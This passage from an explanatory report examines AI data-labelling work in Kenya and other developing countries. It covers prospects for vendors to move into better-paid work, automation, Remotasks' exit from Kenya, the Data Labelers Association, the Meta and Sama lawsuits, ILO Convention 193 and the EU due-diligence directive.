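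India's head start came partly from its earlier trade policy. Restrictions on foreign companies led IBM to leave in 1978, which gave local firms room to grow. When India opened its economy in the 1990s, these firms already had experience, and Indians working in the United States could introduce them to clients. The Philippines entered the market in the early 2000s, mainly by attracting foreign call-centre companies with its English-speaking graduates.

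Kenya may find it harder to repeat India's rise through data work. Programmers who build a payroll system learn something they can use for the next client. Annotators often see one small part of a product and don't know what it is for, and the instructions they help to improve belong to the client. New suppliers also have to compete with India and the Philippines, which still sell cheaper services. African countries together accounted for about 0.9 per cent of world exports of digitally delivered services in 2023, compared with India's 6 per cent.

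### What governments have tried

Governments have mostly used training, infrastructure and tax breaks. India has subsidised software parks for exporters since 1991. The Philippine government paid for more than 65,000 people to take short courses for call-centre jobs. Kenya invested in internet connections, and its Ajira programme trains young people to find freelance work online.

Newer plans are more ambitious. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, pays for computing power, datasets and start-ups, and for labs in smaller cities that teach basic data and AI skills. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 prioritises digital infrastructure, data and local research. China has gone further in treating data labelling as a separate industry, with growth targets and skill certificates.

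It's too early to tell whether these plans will move vendors into design. India and the Philippines gained millions of jobs under their older policies, but some of those jobs would have existed without government help. Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed representatives of 40 exporting firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Many expected to need large-scale retraining because of AI, but it had yet to happen. Firms also saw the government response as slow and incoherent.

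In the Nairobi trial, trainees who could not apply to Sama gained little, which suggests that courses alone are not enough. Kenya may also already have enough educated workers. Zawya's *Kenyans, Ugandans gaining little from AI jobs despite high training* reports that the UN's trade and development agency found that graduates in Kenya and India, including some with science and engineering degrees, often ended up doing fairly simple annotation. If these countries already have more skilled people than skilled jobs, helping local companies win customers could do more than another training scheme.

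### Building datasets without a foreign client

Brazilian shoemakers learned to design and sell their own shoes mainly by serving customers in Brazil and elsewhere in Latin America. These buyers were often small and wanted finished designs, so they had no reason to stop suppliers from designing shoes. African researchers have done something similar by making datasets for their own languages, which large technology companies long neglected.

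The best-known example is Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers founded in 2019. In 2021 its members published MasakhaNER, a dataset in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Native speakers marked dates and the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The work resembles ordinary annotation, but members of the network chose the languages, organised the labelling, tested models on the results and published the paper under their own names.

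This is functional upgrading in research, though not yet in business. Masakhane depends heavily on grants and volunteers, and anyone, including foreign companies, can use its public datasets for free. The skills can still lead to local businesses. Jade Abbott, one of Masakhane's founders, also co-founded Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that released a small language model for five African languages in 2024.

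Governments and companies can build on local languages too. Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe a collection of spoken Uzbek created as a foundation for AI tools in Uzbekistan. This route is most promising where local knowledge is scarce abroad and local customers will pay for the product. It offers less to a vendor that outlines cars in images for foreign companies, unless the vendor finds another market.

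Moving up to better-paid AI work doesn't require training the largest models. Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out that a few companies control the chips, computing power and data needed for those models, but that firms in developing countries can adapt existing models for particular uses. An annotation vendor in Nairobi might build a Swahili customer-service tool this way, but it would still depend on the owner of the original model, much as it now depends on its clients.

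### Are entry-level tasks disappearing?

Simple data work can be a country's first step towards better-paid AI work only if clients still need people to do it. Software is taking over parts of the work. Wu and colleagues say this is partly why Chinese annotators' wages fell, and Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk. An AI model did most of the annotation for Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of research papers, at a small fraction of the cost of human labour.

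The evidence on jobs is less clear. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that firms reported AI displacing only a modest number of workers, mainly junior and lower-skilled ones. In some economies, job adverts in digital services fell after ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had not recovered by the time of the study. Interest rates were also rising in many countries when adverts fell, so AI may not have caused all of the fall. The study covers call centres, software and other services, and does not report job losses in annotation separately.

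AI companies can also use models to generate training data, which might reduce the need for human labels. GIZ argues that people still need to check and correct this synthetic data, which often repeats existing biases or lacks context. Some human work will therefore probably remain, but checking a sample from a million generated examples could take far fewer people than writing or labelling them all. GIZ's report draws on earlier research and consultations with workers and experts, and does not measure how many jobs synthetic data has removed or created.

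Automation can make a country appear to be upgrading when it is losing work. For example, if software took over all of a vendor's simple tasks while demand for complex ones doubled, the vendor would do only complex work but could still have less work overall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on simple tasks, at $300 a month | 80 | 0 |
| Workers on complex tasks, at $500 a month | 20 | 40 |
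| Average monthly pay | $340 | $500 |
| Total monthly wages | $34,000 | $20,000 |

Average pay rises by nearly half, but 60 people lose their jobs and the vendor's workers earn $14,000 a month less in total. A government that measured success only by average pay would miss these losses.

New vendors could find it particularly hard to move up. Buyers once helped inexperienced shoemakers in Brazil because they wanted cheap shoes that other suppliers could not yet provide. If software does the simple labelling, a lead firm has less reason to teach an inexperienced vendor and may give the remaining work to one that already has skilled staff. Bjurman Bergman and Wang see signs that AI is shifting value towards larger, multinational and more skilled firms. This shift could benefit India's software exporters, but a small annotation company in Uganda might never get the chance to learn.

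### Following workers and vendors for longer

Claims that data work does not lead to better jobs often rely on evidence about current conditions. *Data from the South, AI in the North*, by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, lists a lack of opportunities for advancement among data workers' problems, but draws on other people's research. Malagasy companies promoted few of their annotators, but this does not show what happened to those who moved elsewhere. In *Hidden Underbelly of the Silicon Valley*, Okinyi, Mathenge and Anwar point out that researchers have paid little attention to data workers' movement between occupations. They describe a large survey of data workers in Kenya and Uganda, conducted with two former data workers, that is meant to help fill this gap.

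Researchers would need to follow annotators for five or ten years, including those who leave the industry, and compare them with similar people who never joined it. They could start with the Nairobi trial, which began enrolling people in 2017. Another survey in 2027 would show what those people were doing about ten years later. The comparison would be less reliable than before, because people in the control group could have applied to Sama after a year or two, but randomly assigned groups would still be better than a sample of volunteers.

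Researchers need to study vendors separately from workers, because workers can build good careers even if the company that first hired them never moves up to better-paid work. They could track a group of vendors from their first contracts and record who wrote the labelling schemes, who owned the datasets, how much revenue came from local customers and how the profits were divided. They would have to include vendors that closed, because studying only the survivors would make upgrading look easier than it is.

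## Can workers and governments change the terms?

A country can take decades to move up to better-paid AI work, so annotators would gain sooner if clients paid more for the work they already do. Workers' groups, courts and governments have tried to improve annotators' terms, but a client that dislikes the new terms may be able to buy its labels from another country.

### When it pays to leave

Suppose a vendor in Nairobi raises wages and increases its price from $6 to $7 an hour, while a vendor in Kampala, Uganda, still charges $6. A client that moves the work saves $1 an hour, but first has to pay $6 an hour while the new team learns the job. It therefore takes six working days to recover the cost of each day of training.

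| Task | Days of training | Working days before the move pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging simple images | 1 | 6 |
| Outlining street scenes | 10 | 60 |
| Checking an AI agent's steps | 40 | 240 |

These training times are illustrative. A client with a six-month project would move the tagging and the street scenes but leave the agent-checking in Nairobi. If the price had risen by only 50 cents, every move would take twice as long to pay off. But a vendor in Kampala that already had a trained team could take over almost at once, so annotators have less bargaining power when many vendors offer the same service.

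Some work is hard to move for other reasons. A client that needs people who know Kenyan slang can't find them in Manila, and one with secret data may not want to show it to another company. A client may also stay with a vendor to protect its own reputation. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, so it could face criticism for dropping a vendor whose staff had just asked for these things. This pressure only works if the public knows who the client is, and non-disclosure agreements often hide that. Few of these protections apply on open platforms with simple tasks, which are the nearest thing in data work to Graham and Anwar's planetary labour market.

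### Remotasks leaves Kenya

In March 2024, Scale AI's platform Remotasks abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email in which Remotasks told users it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March. Remotasks promised to pay for completed work but gave no specific reason for leaving.

The closure came as workers were starting to complain publicly, according to CBS News. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said the platform would close people's accounts just before payday and accuse them of breaking a rule. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

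Kenyan complaints probably do not fully explain the closure, because Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month, according to Gold's Computerworld summary of a Rest of World report. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) discusses the closure as discrimination against workers because of where they live. Fraud, poor-quality work or falling demand for simple tasks could also explain why the platform left several countries at once. Scale AI's error rates and order volumes for each country would help distinguish between these explanations.

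Whatever the reason, leaving was easy. Remotasks' workers were contractors, so the platform could end the relationship by email.

### The Data Labelers Association

Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a collective in late 2023. They wanted to start a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 instead, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The founders had trained thousands of new labellers and still had their contact details. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined in the first week and that membership reached 800 within a few months.

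The association wants better pay, mental health support and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. It has also proposed a code of conduct that would give labellers employment contracts, breaks, the right to organise and psychological help if they work with harmful material. In June 2026 it joined five other Kenyan groups in calling for an international treaty on platform work, as The Standard (2026) reported.

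So far it seems mainly to have recruited members and attracted publicity. The code of conduct was still a proposal in October 2025. Most members keep their membership secret because they fear that platforms will punish them, which makes it hard to bargain openly or threaten a strike. Kenya's ride-hailing drivers, whom the public sees every day, have had more success. SOMO's *Kenya* credits their organising with limiting the damage after companies weakened a proposed cap on commissions.

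The association's founders tell its history in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project edited by Milagros Miceli and colleagues in which data workers research their own workplaces. They describe getting advice from a works council (an elected body that represents employees) in Essen, Germany, and help from the Kenyan group Siasa Place. Okinyi's interviews about Remotasks are part of the same project. He had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, so he knew what to ask and could probably reach people who would not talk to an outsider. This method is less suited to measuring how common a problem is, because researchers who also campaign may mostly meet people who share their complaints.

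### The cases against Meta and Sama

Content moderators, who decided which posts should stay on Facebook, brought Kenya's main lawsuits over outsourced digital work. Their work differed from annotation, but the arrangement was the same, with Sama employing them and Meta buying the service.

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, he alleges that Sama advertised the jobs under misleading titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing posts. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder, tried to form a union and lost his job. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. He wants compensation for current and former staff, and for outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees.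 If the court granted this last demand, Meta's pay scale would replace local wages as the standard.

A second group of 183 moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta closed the Nairobi moderation centre that Sama ran. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Over 150 workers formed a moderators' union that May, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*.

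Meta argued in both cases that it was not registered in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. Kenyan judges rejected these arguments at the preliminary stage, as Nothias, a researcher at New York University, explains. In Motaung's case, the court accepted that Meta did business in Kenya because it offered its products there and earned money from advertising. In the other, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could continue.

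The moderators have found it much harder to get a final result. Mediation failed in 2023, and their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time". allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed its rulings in both cases in February 2026. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) summarises an April report that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, but the summary does not make clear whether the court awarded them any money or decided only a preliminary point. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation in November. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

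Annotators could find it harder to use the same arguments. A carmaker that sells nothing in Kenya has no advertising revenue there, and annotators who use the vendor's software have less evidence that the client controls their work. A client that leaves before anyone sues may also be harder to bring to court. In a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Meta's review centre was open in Nairobi when the claim began. Sama stopped the work three months later (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

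Kenyan law may be becoming more helpful to unions. In June 2026 a court ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling could help people who work alongside a client's own staff, but annotators whose client has no staff in Kenya may have no agreement to share.

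### The government's response and the lost contract

Kenya's government took the threat of relocation seriously. President William Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its troubles in Kenya, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. At a public meeting covered by TIME, he told outsourcing companies that he had changed the law so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter".

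The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 may not do what Ruto promised. According to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, it would make vendors answerable to their employees, which would help the client more than the vendor. The Senate majority leader, who sponsored the Bill, said it would attract investors while respecting labour law (Kenyans.co.ke). By September 2025, tech workers were asking the High Court to reject it. They argued that the Senate had acted unconstitutionally and that technology companies had lobbied for the change (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya*). A company's threat to leave can therefore influence politics even if the company stays.

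Sama later lost Meta's business anyway. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after failing to persuade Meta to continue. This looks like the outcome Ruto feared, but if the lawsuits drove Meta away, they did so slowly. The announcement came nearly four years after Motaung sued, and Context's *Meta’s main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reports that when Sama gave up moderation in 2023, it said it would go on labelling data for Meta. It is unclear whether the work moved to a cheaper country, moved to a more expensive one or ended.

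### A treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions set the ILO's standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first treaty devoted to platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). De Stefano, a law professor, helped the workers' side in the negotiations and tends to read unclear passages in workers' favour.

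The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a company or person that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. This excludes websites that only display job adverts. The convention covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and contractors as well as employees. RIPESS (2026), a network of solidarity-economy groups, lists data labelling among the work it covers. Governments can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they give reasons.

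It is less certain that the Convention covers employees of outsourcing centres. It covers subcontractors only if there is a platform somewhere in the chain, and an office where human supervisors hand out the work may not count as a platform.

The Convention binds only governments that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, which will be June 2027 at the earliest. Suppose Kenya has ratified it and passed the necessary laws, and a Californian platform's software closes a Nairobi labeller's account and withholds $80. She could demand a written explanation and a review with some human involvement. She could also challenge the closure if the real reason was unlawful, such as her union membership. As a contractor, she could not demand the minimum wage, because governments only have to consider extending it to contractors.

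If the platform ignored her, she would need a court. Kenya has to apply the Convention to platforms operating in its territory, but a company with no Kenyan office might deny that it operates there. A Bill proposed in 2025 could help by allowing people to sue unregistered foreign companies in Kenya (Lawi, 2025, *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya*). But the platform's terms might still require her to sue in California under Californian law. Under the Convention, the law of the country where people work should "preferably" apply, taking the contract into account. De Stefano argues that governments can't allow such a clause if it prevents workers from getting a remedy, as it surely would in a dispute over $80, but a judge might give the contract more weight. Even if she won in Nairobi, she could struggle to collect the money from a company with no assets in Kenya.

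Her claim would be weaker still against the AI company that bought the labels. The Convention requires governments to impose duties on platforms and on the intermediaries between them and the workers, but not on clients. Even if the company had insisted on the price that kept her pay low, it would owe her nothing under the Convention.

### What Europe still requires

The European Union's due diligence directive places duties on the client. The version that entered into force in July 2024 required large companies to respect human rights and the environment and included a common European rule on compensation for victims, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre explains. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), the EU cut the directive back before companies had to comply, and governments adopted the final text of that reform on 24 February 2026.

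The directive now broadly covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Companies no longer have to map their whole supply chain. They can concentrate on where harm is most likely and, if two problems are equally severe, deal with direct business partners first, as Mondaq's *EU's Omnibus I Package* explains. National laws will govern compensation, and fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Governments have until July 2028 to pass these laws and companies until July 2029 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*.

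Suppose that in 2030 a labeller at a Nairobi outsourcing centre becomes seriously ill after months of marking violent videos for a company in Paris. To use the directive, she would first have to identify the client, which secrecy may prevent. The client would also have to be large enough for the directive to cover it. The French start-ups behind the canteen till and the shop cameras would almost certainly be too small, though a big retailer that used the cameras might not be. The directive can reach Meta, in California, more easily than these start-ups because Meta's European sales are far above the threshold.

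If a worker in Kenya were harmed by videos she watched for her job, and a large client bought directly from her employer, she could argue that the client should have expected this harm and checked that staff had psychological support. If four intermediaries stood between them, as in the voice-assistant chain that Tubaro and Casilli's team traced, the client could reply that it had reasonably dealt with its direct suppliers first. She would also need a lawyer in France, where a court might decide her claim under Kenyan law because the injury happened in Kenya. A fine on the company would not compensate her.

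France's own duty-of-vigilance law, passed in 2017, may offer an earlier route. It required companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to plan against serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. It would not help against a small start-up either.

### Testing the relocation threat

World-systems theorists would expect a poor country's government to weaken workers' rights to keep foreign clients, as Ruto promised to do. They would find it harder to explain why Kenyan judges repeatedly ruled against one of the world's richest companies. Convention 193 could make it easier for supplying countries to raise wages together, as Emmanuel's version of the theory would require, but it does not set a common wage.

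The Kenyan cases support labour geographers' claim that local institutions matter. Kenya's constitution protects the right to unionise, which gave Motaung grounds to sue that he might not have had elsewhere. The cases give less support to Herod's larger claim, since none of the campaigns seems to have persuaded a client to stay or pay more.

Economists would expect clients to leave when higher pay costs them more than moving would. The departures of Remotasks and Meta are poor tests of this theory, because clients can also leave when pay hasn't risen. Some economists would also agree with Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, who said that paying much more than local wages would "distort local labor markets".

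A better test would be a pay rise or new law in one country but not its neighbours. If Kenya ratified Convention 193 and Uganda did not, researchers could compare how many hours the same clients ordered in each country before and after Kenya's ratification. They would have to compare similar tasks, because software might be replacing simple labelling in both places. They would also have to find out where any lost work went.

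If the economists are right, Kenya should lose most of the tasks that take a day to learn and few of those that take months. Labour geographers would expect smaller losses where workers had organised or the public knew the client's name. World-systems theorists would look above all at whether even the tasks that take months to learn moved to poorer countries within several years and wages fell back.

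A pay rise can leave workers better off as a group even if they lose some work. For Sama's annotators on the OpenAI contract, an extra dollar an hour would have raised take-home pay from about $1.40 to $2.40 an hour. Their total pay would have fallen only if the client had cut their hours by more than 42 per cent. With a 20 per cent cut, it would still have risen by 37 per cent, although anyone who lost their job could have ended up much worse off.
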